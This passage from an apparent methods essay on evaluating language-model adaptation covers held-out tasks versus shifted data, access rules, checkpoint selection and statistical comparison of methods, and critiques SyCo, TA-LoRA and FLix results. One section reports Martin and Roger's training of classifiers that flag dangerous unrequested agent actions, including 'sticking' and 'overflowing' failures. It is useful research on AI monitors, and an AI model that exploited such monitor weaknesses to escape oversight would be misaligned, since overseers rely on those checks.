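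Synthetic perturbation needs no new texts. The evaluator alters the test inputs, for instance by adding spelling mistakes or rewording sentences. In their robustness survey, Zhang and colleagues treat natural shift as any difference between the training and test distributions, whereas a perturbation turns a pair $(x,y)$ into $(x+\delta,\,y)$. The second form has a practical advantage, which is that every altered input $x'$ has an original. With $n$ test items, the evaluator can compute

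$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(M_\theta(I,x_i),y_i)-s(M_\theta(I,x_i'),y_i)\big],$$

the average loss caused by the alteration, with topic, label frequencies and difficulty all held fixed. No natural shift permits such a clean comparison. In exchange, the result applies only to the alterations that the evaluator thought of. It also assumes that $y$ is still right. A program that deletes random words will sooner or later delete the "not" from "not clean", so somebody has to read a sample.

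### What SyCo's "Unseen Data" scores measure

SyCo's "Unseen Data" track uses this last method, whereas TA-LoRA's leaves the inputs unchanged. Neither the current SyCo paper nor its supplement explains what the perturbations are. In an earlier version, Zhang and colleagues give "paraphrasing, noise" as examples but don't state how much of each text they changed. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the test or judge how severe it is.

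TA-LoRA's scores in the two papers don't isolate the effect of the perturbations, because the base models differ. Zhang and colleagues ran TA-LoRA on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, while the SyCo results come from Qwen3 with 8 billion. TA-LoRA averages 83.4 in its own paper and 82.9 in the earlier SyCo version, but the stronger base model could be offsetting a loss much larger than half a point. On the inference dataset CMNLI, TA-LoRA even scores higher on the perturbed inputs (74.6) than on the clean ones (73.3). SyCo's own 85.4 is harder still to compare, because SyCo updates its weights on the test inputs and uses labelled source examples while it does so.

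The baselines in that earlier version have a more serious problem. The table gives results for three of the eight source datasets and the average over all eight.

| Method | Inputs | AFQMC | THUCNews | CMNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning (TA-LoRA paper) | clean | 83.2 | 76.8 | 59.8 | 73.4 |
| Prompt tuning (SyCo paper) | perturbed | 83.20 | 76.80 | 59.80 | 73.44 |
| TENT | perturbed | 83.93 | 78.05 | 60.66 | 74.04 |
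| ClusT3 | perturbed | 85.15 | 80.13 | 62.09 | 75.04 |
| FOA | perturbed | 86.38 | 82.20 | 63.53 | 76.04 |
| POEM | perturbed | 87.60 | 84.28 | 64.96 | 77.04 |
| T²ARD | perturbed | 88.83 | 86.35 | 66.40 | 78.04 |

Prompt tuning has the same score on perturbed inputs as on clean ones on each of the eight datasets, despite the change of base model. That row was most likely carried over from the older paper. In the five rows below it, from TENT to T²ARD, each test-time method beats the one before it by a constant amount on each dataset, such as about 1.22 points on AFQMC and about 2.07 on THUCNews. Separately measured scores would almost never be so evenly spaced. Until someone explains these six rows, they aren't evidence of how any method handles perturbed text.

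Even with sound baselines, the track would measure something narrow. The training recipe in both papers enlarges the small source datasets by substituting synonyms and by randomly adding and deleting text. If SyCo's "noise" is of the same kind, some of the supposedly shifted inputs resemble the training data. SyCo's test-time loss also pushes the model to treat a question and its paraphrase alike, so it trains the model on paraphrasing, one of the two named perturbations, during the test. A good score then shows that this training worked, but is weak evidence of how well the model handles tweets.

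### Crossing tasks with data

So far each test has changed one thing on purpose, the task or the data. In practice, tests of new tasks nearly always change both, because a new dataset arrives with its own texts. A crossed design separates the two changes by asking each question about each kind of text:

| | Hotel reviews (familiar data) | Tweets about hotels (shifted data) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the writer pleased? (source task) | ordinary test score | $A_{\text{data}}$ |
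| Which language is this? (new task) | seldom tested | usual test of a new task |

Raw scores in the four cells are hard to compare, since naming a language is easier than detecting sarcasm. The evaluator can deal with most of this by running the base model in every cell and working with the gain $G$, the adapted model's score minus the base model's. If a new task and new data affected the model independently, the gains would add up, and three cells would predict the fourth:

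$$G_{\text{new task, familiar data}}=G_{\text{new task, shifted data}}+G_{\text{source task, familiar data}}-G_{\text{source task, shifted data}}.$$

Suppose adaptation raises scores by 20 points on sentiment in reviews, 12 on sentiment in tweets and 5 on language identification in tweets. The predicted gain on language identification in reviews is then 5 + (20 − 12) = 13 points. If the score instead falls by 30 points, the model has a problem that didn't show up in the other three combinations.

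The lower left cell needs a carefully chosen question. Suppose both questions have yes-or-no answers, and their correct answers match on a share $a$ of the test inputs. A model that ignores the new question and answers the old one perfectly will score $a$. If complaints come mostly from French guests, this model will appear to answer "Is the guest French?" well. The evaluator should tabulate both sets of labels before the test and balance them so that $a$ is near one half.

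### Languages as the second axis

Multilingual studies come closest to this design because the same tasks exist in many languages. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presents BLOOMZ, covers the lower row. The researchers started from multilingual base models, tuned some versions on English tasks only and others on tasks in 46 languages, and kept whole task types out of the tuning data, much as T0's developers had. Giving the English-only version a held-out task in another language tests a new task on shifted data. That version generalised there too, for languages in the base model's pretraining data, and tuning on multilingual tasks improved the results further. Because those languages were new only relative to the tuning data, the shift was milder than it would be for entirely new languages.

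FLix covers the upper row. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Generalization across Languages and Tasks using Featurized Low-Rank Mixtures*, give each task and each language its own pair of low-rank matrices. An input $x$ switches on the pairs that apply to it, so that the model computes with

$$W(x)=W_0+\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i^A\phi_i^B,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is 1 if the input has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. To parse a Bengali sentence into a formal command, the model adds the pair for parsing and the pair for Bengali, even if it never trained on the two together. For a language absent from adaptation, it uses the task's pair alone. During training, features drop out at random with probability 0.7, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on having every label present.

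Every test task in the FLix study is also a source task, so the study provides no evidence about new tasks. It does divide the data axis more finely. A language can be familiar from adaptation on the same task, familiar only from adaptation on other tasks, or absent from adaptation. The middle level matters when filling in the four cells, because "familiar data" could mean either of the first two.

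Lin and colleagues report their largest gain on parsing, for nine languages that they left out of the parsing data but included in other tasks. Their method scored 14.2 points higher on these languages than the better of two ordinary LoRA models. Their appendix gives scores by language, so readers can also compute how each method did on the same nine languages when the parsing data included them.

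| Method | Nine languages included | Nine languages held out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, equal computation | 31.5 | 17.7 | −13.8 |
| LoRA, equal number of parameters | 43.4 | 28.4 | −15.0 |
| FLix | 42.6 | 42.6 | 0 |

The scores reported for FLix without training data in these languages probably repeat those of the model that was trained on them. All nine test scores and all nine validation scores are the same to the decimal in both conditions. Two separate models could not plausibly produce this match, especially since their training mixtures also differed in other ways. Without the correct held-out scores, the 14.2-point gain that Lin and colleagues report in their abstract is unsupported.

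The remaining results are more modest and look sound. On question answering in 18 languages absent from adaptation, FLix averages 77.2 against about 74.7 for both LoRA models. It beats the LoRA model with equal computation in 17 of the 18 languages and the larger one in all 18. On Hindi and Tamil, which it had seen in other tasks, it leads by 0.7 points. (The main table and the appendix give different scores for the two LoRA models there, but the best LoRA score is 82.1 in both.) Separate parameters for tasks and languages seem to add two or three points on a familiar task in a new language.

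### A new question about familiar data

Unlike the two studies above, Martin and Roger test the lower left cell in the strict sense, where the model gets a new question about the same kind of text it trained on. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA to give a single-token answer to a yes-or-no question about a text, and then changed the question, the text or both.

One training set consisted of synthetic conversations, with the question whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack or similar harm. The main target was the set of agent transcripts, with the question whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. Both the question and the texts were new. Martin and Roger measured how much of the benefit of direct training carried over:

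$$R=\frac{S_{\text{cyber}}-S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{direct}}-S_{\text{base}}}=0.75,$$

where the subscripts give what the model trained on. Since $S_{\text{direct}}$ comes from a model that trained on two environments and took its test in two others, the cyber model recovered 75% of what direct training achieves on shifted data. Against a model trained in the test environments themselves, the share might be lower. Transfer also depended on the source, with the cyber conversations helping more than film reviews or conversations about chemical weapons. When Martin and Roger combined the cyber conversations with the agent training data, the agent scores were still improving at 14 cyber examples for each agent example.

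On conversations like those in training, however, the cyber model kept answering yes for the harmful ones when the question was changed to "Is the user French?", though it had answered correctly before the training. Martin and Roger call this sticking. They also describe a related failure, overflowing, in which a model trained to flag only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, although the prompt did not ask for this.

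This can happen because every cyber conversation in the training data came with the same question. The rules "answer the question in the prompt" and "say yes to harmful conversations" therefore fitted the examples equally well, and the loss did not favour the first. The model may be less likely to follow the second rule on unfamiliar texts. Martin and Roger think sticking did not occur in their transfer experiment because the agent transcripts were different enough from the conversations.

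Their experiment does not rule out a less favourable explanation of the 75%. A model that had become a general detector of harm would also do well at spotting dangerous agents, because the two questions often have the same answer. In the terms used above, $a$ could be well over one half. Some of the apparent transfer to a new task might then be the model doing the old task on new texts. The question about French users separates the two explanations because nationality has no obvious connection with harm.

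Several ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. Martin and Roger reworded the training question and replaced the answers "0" and "1" with "no" and "yes", and performance stayed the same. That rules out dependence on exact wording, but a model that had stopped reading the question would also pass this test. They also ran a model trained on 42,000 cyber examples on two benchmarks. It scored 0.856 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 0.596 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.854 and 0.595 before training. Both benchmarks pose new tasks on new data, so they belong in the lower right cell, where training had not lowered the model's scores.

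Further training on general instruction-following data largely removed both failures but slightly worsened performance on the original classification task. An instruction example in their data has about 4,000 answer tokens and a classification example has one, so classification examples contribute little to a loss averaged over tokens when the two are mixed. One experiment with the agent transcripts had 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million instruction tokens. The benefit of classification training faded when Martin and Roger shuffled the two together, but it survived the much longer instruction stage when they did all the classification training first. This held at all three model sizes, from 8 to 235 billion weights. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 in a shuffled mixture also worked, though they tried this only on the smallest model.

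## Deciding what the model may learn from the target task

A held-out task is new to the model when source training ends, but the evaluator can still let the model learn about it before or during the test. Suppose the booking site has held out language identification. It could give the adapted model only the question, or the question plus 32 labelled reviews, 10,000 labelled reviews, or many unlabelled reviews. A paper could report any of the four results as a score on an "unseen task".

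### Four access rules

| What the model gets | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| the instruction only | generalisation without training on the target |
| a few labelled examples | how quickly the model learns the target |
| the full labelled training set | the adapted model's value as a starting point |
| the test inputs without labels | improvement without the right answers |

T0's developers applied the first rule strictly. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports the median score across several prompts for each held-out dataset, because picking the best prompt would have required labelled target examples. The developers did, however, keep T0 from losing points for answers in the wrong form. When a question had a fixed set of answers, they computed the log-probability of each one and counted the most probable as the model's choice.

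Without such help, a model can score badly just because its answers are in the wrong format. *A Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning Approach through Multitask Prompt Distillation and Decomposition* (2026) compares three adaptation methods on clinical tasks with 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 labelled examples. With no examples, all three scored close to zero on every type of task, and the paper concludes that instructions are not enough for clinical work. But the tasks include natural language inference, where random guessing among the allowed labels would score well above zero. The models probably gave answers that the scoring program couldn't match to any label. If so, little can be inferred from these scores about the models' ability.

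For the second rule, Sun and colleagues describe a careful procedure in their study of MP2. They drew 32 training examples at random from each target's training set and another 32 as a development set for choosing settings, with the labels balanced in both. For tasks with more than five labels, they took eight examples per label, or 120 for the 15 topics of TNews. They tested on the original development set and repeated everything with five random seeds. The second set of 32 matters because an evaluator who trains on 32 examples but chooses the learning rate on thousands has used thousands of labels.

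To see what the full training set changes, let $S_k(\theta)$ be the target score after training from starting weights $\theta$ on $k$ labelled target examples. The contribution of the source tasks is then

$$V_k=S_k(\theta_{\text{adapted}})-S_k(\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Suppose the adapted model scores 60 and the base model scores 45 without any target examples. After both train on 10,000 target examples, they score 91 and 90. Training on the source data added 15 points at the start but only 1 point at the end, because the base model learned most of the same things from the target examples. Readers can't calculate either gain from the score of 91 alone.

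The contribution doesn't always vanish, however. In the clinical study, a prompt built from several source tasks still beat a prompt trained from a random start by 6.1% to 6.6% on average after both had used the full target datasets. (The first method also divides up its parameters differently, so the starting point may not deserve all the credit.)

SyCo falls under the fourth rule but has access to more than unlabelled inputs. It uses a written description of the target task to find the most similar source task, copies that task's adapter, and rewrites the target prompt to fit the source task's template. During the test, it also trains on a fixed set of fewer than 100 labelled source examples. Zhang and colleagues chose these in advance, preferring examples for which the source models scored the best answer far above the second best.

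Those few examples account for a good part of SyCo's reported lead. The strongest competitor, which combines TA-LoRA's starting point with the test-time method T²ARD, has no source examples. It averages 75.48 on unseen tasks against SyCo's 78.01, a gap of 2.53 points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses the source examples, SyCo fell 1.15 points to 76.86. On perturbed data, where SyCo led by 2.02 points, the same change lowered its score by 1.46. A fair comparison would give the competitor the same examples, which might help it either more or less than they help SyCo.

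### TA-LoRA with 16 examples and with "full data"

TA-LoRA's published results show how much can depend on an unwritten access rule. The main table reports what Zhang and colleagues call "full-data" adaptation, and a second table gives scores with 16, 32 and 64 labelled target examples. The following table combines the two. MPT distils several source prompts into one, and C3, the multiple-choice dataset, is the only target that isn't closely related to any of the sources.

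| "Unseen Task" score | "Full-data" | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, average | 66.7 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 71.5 |
| MPT, average | 71.7 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| TA-LoRA, average | 74.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| MPT, C3 only | 50.0 | 50.3 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| TA-LoRA, C3 only | 42.0 | 44.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 |

All three methods do better with 16 examples than with "full data". This holds for 21 of the 24 method-dataset pairs, so one odd dataset can't be the cause. Zhang and colleagues never define "full-data", and two readings are plausible.

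The term could mean the full training set of each target. *Multitask Prompt Tuning Enables Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023), which introduced MPT, uses "full-dataset" and "few-shot" adaptation in this sense. Zhang and colleagues also present it as an achievement that 32 examples give results comparable to the full dataset on some tasks, which makes sense only if the full dataset offers more to learn from. But this reading would mean that on LCQMC, a question-matching dataset with about 250,000 pairs, TA-LoRA scores 86.7 after training on 16 examples and 80.9 after training on the whole set. More data from the same distribution rarely hurts that much, so the two tables would have to differ in some other way, such as the test items or training settings.

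The other reading is that "full-data" means all the source data and no target data. The scores would then rise steadily from 0 to 64 examples, as expected. Zhang and colleagues describe training on target tasks only when they discuss the few-shot setting. The SyCo paper, by an overlapping team, says that TA-LoRA, MPT and similar baselines were "tested in a zero-shot manner", although this refers to a later experiment with a different base model. The appendix to the TA-LoRA paper says the evaluation uses "the training sets" of the eight targets, which might mean training on them or testing on them. Testing is more likely, because the SyCo paper uses nearly the same phrase for a method that never trains on target labels. The second reading therefore fits better, but it remains a guess.

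TA-LoRA has a higher average than MPT and prompt tuning in every column, so that ranking doesn't depend on the definition. The comparison with full fine-tuning does, because it appears only in the "full-data" table, where TA-LoRA leads by 74.3 to 69.7. If neither method trained on the target tasks, the lead is evidence that TA-LoRA transfers more from the source tasks. If both did, training 1.3 million parameters gave better results than training 7 billion on the same labelled data, which is a more surprising claim. The 4.6-point lead can't be used to support either claim until someone establishes whether the methods trained on the targets.

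Which method wins on C3 also depends on the access rule. TA-LoRA trails MPT by 8.0 points in the "full-data" column and by 5.7 with 16 examples, but leads by 5.1 with 32. TA-LoRA's score rises by 15.7 points between 16 and 32 examples. That jump may not recur with different examples, because a draw of 16 can easily be unlucky and the few-shot table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated draws.

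### Choosing the checkpoint and the settings

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and it can be run with many learning rates and other settings. The access rule should also apply to the data used to choose among these checkpoints and settings.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on held-out examples of the source tasks leaves the target task untouched, but it favours models that have specialised. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained a small model to predict how a genetic variant leads to disease and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar molecular pathways. Accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 0.68 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) to about 0.90 after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at around 0.73 after two to four epochs and was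 back to about 0.68 after 32. Choosing by accuracy on familiar pathways would therefore select a checkpoint well past the peak for unfamiliar ones. *EvoLM* (2025) reports similar timing for a different set of tasks, with familiar scores levelling off at around eight epochs and unfamiliar ones peaking at two to four.

Stopping early doesn't always help. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a base model with 14 billion weights on about 20,000 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one epoch, its score for following instructions had dropped below the base model's. After eight epochs it was 68.9, against 64.2 for the base model, and the score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1 to 63.3. Early checkpoints wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, while later checkpoints wrote shorter,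 more accurate ones. An evaluator who tested the model only after one epoch would have wrongly concluded that the training doesn't generalise. The two studies differ in their training data and in the kind of novelty they test, so an evaluator can't simply adopt a number of epochs from either.

Choosing on labelled target examples would find the right checkpoint in both cases, but the target would then no longer be unseen. Choosing this way can also change which method performs best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods for training image classifiers on several domains and testing them on another. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among the 20 in three ways. The table compares ordinary training on the pooled data (ERM) with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which aims to learn features for which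 the same classifier works best in every domain.

| Data for choosing settings | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

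IRM outperforms ERM only when settings are chosen using the test domain. Nearly all of its gain comes from Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits in which the link between image and label varies from domain to domain. On the other six datasets, IRM still trails ERM by about 1.8 points on average. Some of the 20 IRM runs evidently performed well on the new colours, but researchers couldn't identify them using held-out examples from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. They also ask researchers to label any result that relied on the test domain and to limit how often they use that domain.

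For language models, a compromise based on the second row of the table is to leave out whole source tasks in turn and choose the settings that work best on them. Iyer and colleagues did something similar for OPT-IML, making their design choices on a separate group of held-out tasks. This selects settings for their performance on unseen tasks, which is what the test measures. However, it requires extra training runs and works only if the left-out tasks differ from the training tasks about as much as the real targets do. It also doesn't guarantee better settings, since it did worse in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments than choosing on examples like those used in training.

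Zhang and colleagues don't say which tasks were in the validation set used to choose SyCo's settings. If it contained labelled target examples, those labels influenced the settings even though the test-time updates used none of them.

A small target set may not be worth using anyway. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) picked a checkpoint from each of 60 finished mathematics training runs by its accuracy on validation examples, then tested the chosen checkpoints on other questions. Using about 300 validation examples instead of 32 improved the result by 0.32 points, but that was only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing with 32 examples, the size of MP2's development sets, was therefore about 0.3 points worse on average than keeping the last checkpoint. For 12 runs on commonsense questions, the same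 subtraction gives a loss of about 0.8 points. These tasks were familiar, though, and the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice for Fesser and colleagues' unfamiliar pathways.

The measure used to choose a checkpoint also affects the results. When Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the mathematics results were 0.70 points worse than with the last checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of fine-tuning agents on a stronger model's demonstrations, found that loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that solved the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later.

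Chang and colleagues also tried choosing a checkpoint without labels. They kept the one whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the checkpoints, and this worked about as well as choosing by accuracy. An evaluator could do the same with the test questions, but only if the access rule allows the method to use unlabelled test inputs.

Giving every method the same settings can favour one of them. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on mathematics word problems at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 52.82. Plain LoRA starts with small gradients, so it had barely learned at that rate. Such gains often disappeared once the researchers tried a wide range of learning rates. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) therefore tunes several settings separately for each variant. In a test on unseen tasks, each method should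 get the same number of trials and the same data for choosing among its trials.

### Designing the test stream

With test-time adaptation, the evaluator also has to decide which inputs arrive together and in what order. For SyCo's unseen-task test, Zhang and colleagues mixed different target tasks in every batch and left out the source tasks, to imitate deployment, where a model receives many kinds of requests.

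Mixing tasks affects SyCo's updates in at least two ways. First, part of its loss pushes a question's internal representation away from that of another question in the same batch. In a mixed batch, the other question may come from a different task and be easy to tell apart, whereas in a single-task batch it is always of the same kind. Second, SyCo raises the learning rate to 1.3 times the base rate only if the model's entropy has fallen and its likelihood has risen, each in at least 40 of the last 50 steps. A smaller increase is possible when only one of these conditions holds and the model's repeated answers have also become more consistent. Otherwise, the rate stays at a tenth of the base rate. In a mixed stream, entropy also varies with the share of difficult tasks in each batch, so long runs of improvement should be rarer and the updates smaller. The same method could therefore score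 differently on the same questions if they arrived one task at a time.

The order of the tasks also matters if the model keeps its updates from one task to the next. If sentiment questions come first, the updates they cause are still in the weights when the natural language inference questions arrive. Results from a single order can't show whether a method is good or the order happened to favor it. An evaluator can run several random orders and one in which each task arrives as a block, then repeat the blocked run with the weights restored after each task. The difference between the two blocked runs shows how much the earlier tasks helped or hurt performance on the later ones.

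Evaluators also have to make clear which answers count. SyCo's published algorithm records each batch's answers before updating the weights on that batch, but according to a figure caption, the final answers come after the updates. The reported averages of 78.01 and 85.37 equal the accuracy that the curves reach at the end of adaptation. If these are end points, they leave out the mistakes the model made earlier. Suppose accuracy climbs evenly from 70% to 78% during the first half of a stream and then stays there. The end point is 78%, but users got right answers only 76% of the time. The gap would be wider if the same climb were part of a shorter stream.

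## Comparing methods on two scores

An evaluator comparing methods on two scores wants to know whether the same method leads on both. If two methods swap ranks between the two scores, the cause may be the methods themselves, or it may be one unusual dataset, a lucky training run or a badly tuned baseline. The TA-LoRA paper helps distinguish these causes because it gives every score for eight methods on sixteen datasets.

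### Eight methods in two orders

Zhang and colleagues compare TA-LoRA with full fine-tuning, prompt tuning, MPT and four other methods. The one they call Adapter trains small extra layers inside the frozen model, and BitFit trains only the bias terms. SPoT starts from the prompt of a similar source task, while ATTEMPT mixes several source prompts with a new one. (Here "Unseen Data" means new examples, and "Unseen Task" mostly means new datasets.)

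| Method | "Unseen Data" | Rank | "Unseen Task" | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-LoRA | 83.4 | 1 | 74.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6 | 2 | 69.7 | 5 | 9 |
| MPT | 80.5 | 3 | 71.7 | 2 | 1 |
| ATTEMPT | 79.3 | 4 | 71.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Adapter | 79.0 | 5 | 69.3 | 6 | 1 |
| BitFit | 78.8 | 6 | 69.0 | 7 | 1 |
| SPoT | 78.6 | 7 | 70.6 | 4 | 9 |
| Prompt tuning | 73.4 | 8 | 66.7 | 8 | 0 |

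Full fine-tuning drops from second to fifth, and SPoT rises from seventh to fourth. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree overall. With $n=8$ methods and squared rank differences $d_i^2$ that add up to 22, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 22}{8\times 63}\approx 0.74.$$

A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relation, so the two rankings broadly agree. But much of the agreement comes from TA-LoRA and prompt tuning, which rank first and last on both tests. The correlation for the other six methods is only 0.37.

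Five of the 28 pairs of methods change order between the two scores. In all five, a method that reuses source prompts (SPoT, ATTEMPT or MPT) scores lower on "Unseen Data" but higher on "Unseen Task" than one that does not (full fine-tuning, Adapter or BitFit). One would expect this if source prompts helped with new tasks, but some of the gaps are tiny, such as the 0.2 points between BitFit and SPoT on "Unseen Data".

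The full fine-tuning row also has scores of 51.4, 53.4 and 72.5 on three neighbouring datasets, TNews, OCNLI and LCQMC. Sun and colleagues had earlier published the same three scores for Shallow MP2, the version of their method that adds prompts only at the input, on a far smaller model. The match is unexplained and, with so many rows to compare, could be a coincidence. If somebody copied the numbers by mistake, the true average for full fine-tuning is unknown.

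### TA-LoRA's lead over MPT

TA-LoRA leads MPT by about 3 points on both averages. To estimate whether this lead would hold on other datasets like these, we can treat each dataset as one observation and look at how much the lead varies between them.

| "Unseen Data" | TA-LoRA minus MPT | "Unseen Task" | TA-LoRA minus MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFQMC | +0.6 | ChnSent | +1.7 |
| Amazon | +3.6 | TNews | +5.4 |
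| THUCNews | +1.2 | OCNLI | +15.2 |
| BQ | +6.7 | LCQMC | +5.7 |
| CMNLI | +3.8 | DRCD | −2.5 |
| CMRC-2018 | +4.8 | C3 | −8.0 |
| SanWen | −1.7 | COTE-BD | +2.9 |
| COTE-MFW | +4.7 | FinRE | +0.4 |
| **Mean** | **+3.0** | **Mean** | **+2.6** |
| **Standard deviation** | **2.7** | **Standard deviation** | **6.8** |

If $\bar d$ is the mean lead and $s$ its standard deviation across the eight datasets, the 95% paired $t$ interval is

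$$\bar d\ \pm\ t_{0.975,\,7}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt 8},\qquad t_{0.975,\,7}=2.365.$$

This gives a lead of $2.96\pm 2.28$ points on "Unseen Data", or about 0.7 to 5.2. On "Unseen Task" it gives $2.60\pm 5.66$, or about −3.1 to 8.3, so the published scores there are compatible with no lead on other new datasets.

OCNLI, an inference dataset, strongly affects the second average. Without it, the mean lead over MPT falls from 2.6 points to 0.8 on the remaining seven datasets. MPT scores only 52.9 on OCNLI, well below the 59.8 of plain prompt tuning, which is the worst method overall.

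The interval assumes that the datasets are independent random draws from a larger population, but Zhang and colleagues chose them from an existing collection. It also assumes that the leads roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when one of the eight is 15.2 and the others lie between −8.0 and 5.7. With so few datasets, the interval gives only a rough indication of how little can be concluded from the average lead.

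TA-LoRA's mean leads on source tasks and new tasks differ by just 0.4 points, and the 95% interval for that difference extends almost 6 points in either direction. The interval for the lead itself excludes zero on source tasks and includes it on new tasks, but this doesn't show that the advantage disappears on new tasks. The lead varies more from dataset to dataset on new tasks, so those scores are less informative.

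Someone who cares only about these eight datasets has a narrower question, which is whether another training run would give the same result. Zhang and colleagues print a ± figure beside each TA-LoRA score but none for the other methods, and they don't explain what it measures or how many runs they did. Suppose it is the standard deviation across runs. If runs vary independently on each dataset, the standard deviation of the average is

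$$\frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{8}s_d^2},$$

where $s_d$ is the figure for dataset $d$. This comes to 0.28 points on "Unseen Data" and 0.48 on "Unseen Task". However, all eight target tasks depend on the same source training, so one lucky run could raise every score. If the scores rose and fell together, the standard deviations would be 0.74 and 1.13.

If MPT varies as much as TA-LoRA, the difference between their averages on new tasks has a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The lead of 2.6 points is then between 1.6 and 3.8 standard deviations. It may well be real for these eight datasets, but it is little evidence about others.

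### Testing a reversal

The same calculation can test whether the ranking of two methods reverses between the two scores. Full fine-tuning leads MPT by 1.1 points on "Unseen Data", with an interval of −2.3 to 4.4. On "Unseen Task" it trails by 2.0 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.2, and scores lower on seven of the eight datasets. Its deficit on new tasks is therefore quite consistent, but its lead on source tasks could easily be zero.

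Full fine-tuning loses 3.1 points relative to MPT between the two tests, with an interval of about −0.4 to 6.5. This change is the right measure of whether novelty affects the two methods differently. A rank reversal is a stronger claim because it requires a real lead on one test and a real deficit on the other.

This pair was also singled out only after the whole table had been examined. With 28 pairs and a 5% threshold, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Holm's correction accounts for this by ordering the $p$-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, until one is too large. Full fine-tuning's deficit on new tasks has a $p$-value of about 0.008, which is not significant after the correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, applies such a correction to every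 pair, so that the user can't correct only for the comparisons reported in the paper.

When individual answers are available, evaluators can also pair the methods' results question by question. A hard question lowers every model's score, and pairing keeps this shared variation from counting as uncertainty about which model is better. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the usual paired test from two models to any number by giving each question, or each group of related questions, its own random effect. The paper applies this method to six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. It concludes that claims about pairwise rankings hold up only if the analysis includes both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

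### The loss on C3

TA-LoRA's worst result relative to MPT is on C3, the multiple-choice dataset, where it scores 8.0 points lower than MPT and only prompt tuning does worse. C3 is also the only target without a closely related source, so the novelty of the task type might explain the gap.

The MP2 results show that this can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues trained on 38 sources, two of which, CCPM and DogWhistle, were four-option multiple-choice datasets. Deep MP2, the version that adds prompts inside the layers, still did badly on C3. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds, after training on a few labelled examples of each target.

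| Method | CCPM (multiple-choice source) | C3 (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep MP2 | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 35.4 ± 0.9 |
| Shallow MP2 | 85.3 ± 1.8 | 44.1 ± 1.6 |
| SPoT | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 44.9 ± 0.8 |

C3 is the only one of the study's 14 datasets on which Deep MP2 scored below SPoT, and the 9.5-point deficit is far too large to be variation between seeds. Deep MP2's score of 92.4 on CCPM shows that it had learned to handle multiple-choice questions, but CCPM involves choosing a matching line of verse, which is little preparation for answering questions about a document.

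TA-LoRA and Deep MP2 also both train parameters inside many layers and do especially well on OCNLI and LCQMC, where the model compares two sentences. In the TA-LoRA paper, plain prompt tuning has the same pattern of scores, with unusually good results on those two datasets and the lowest score on C3. TA-LoRA starts from source prompts trained by plain prompt tuning, so it may have inherited the weakness on C3. This is a guess, but an evaluator could test it by varying the starting prompts and the number of layers separately.

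The amount of target data also doesn't determine whether one method overtakes another. TA-LoRA overtook MPT on C3 after training on 32 labelled examples, but Deep MP2 still trailed SPoT with the same number.

### Small reversals in the SyCo results

*Learning from Many and Adapting to the Unknown in Open-set Test Streams* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SyCo. The current version of the paper has a summary table of eight methods. SyCo ranks first on both tests, but four of the 28 pairs of methods rank in a different order on one test than on the other. Those four pairs involve two test-time methods, T²ARD and POEM. POEM monitors the entropy of the model's predictions for signs of a shift and updates the model accordingly.

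| Comparison | Difference on unseen tasks | Difference on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
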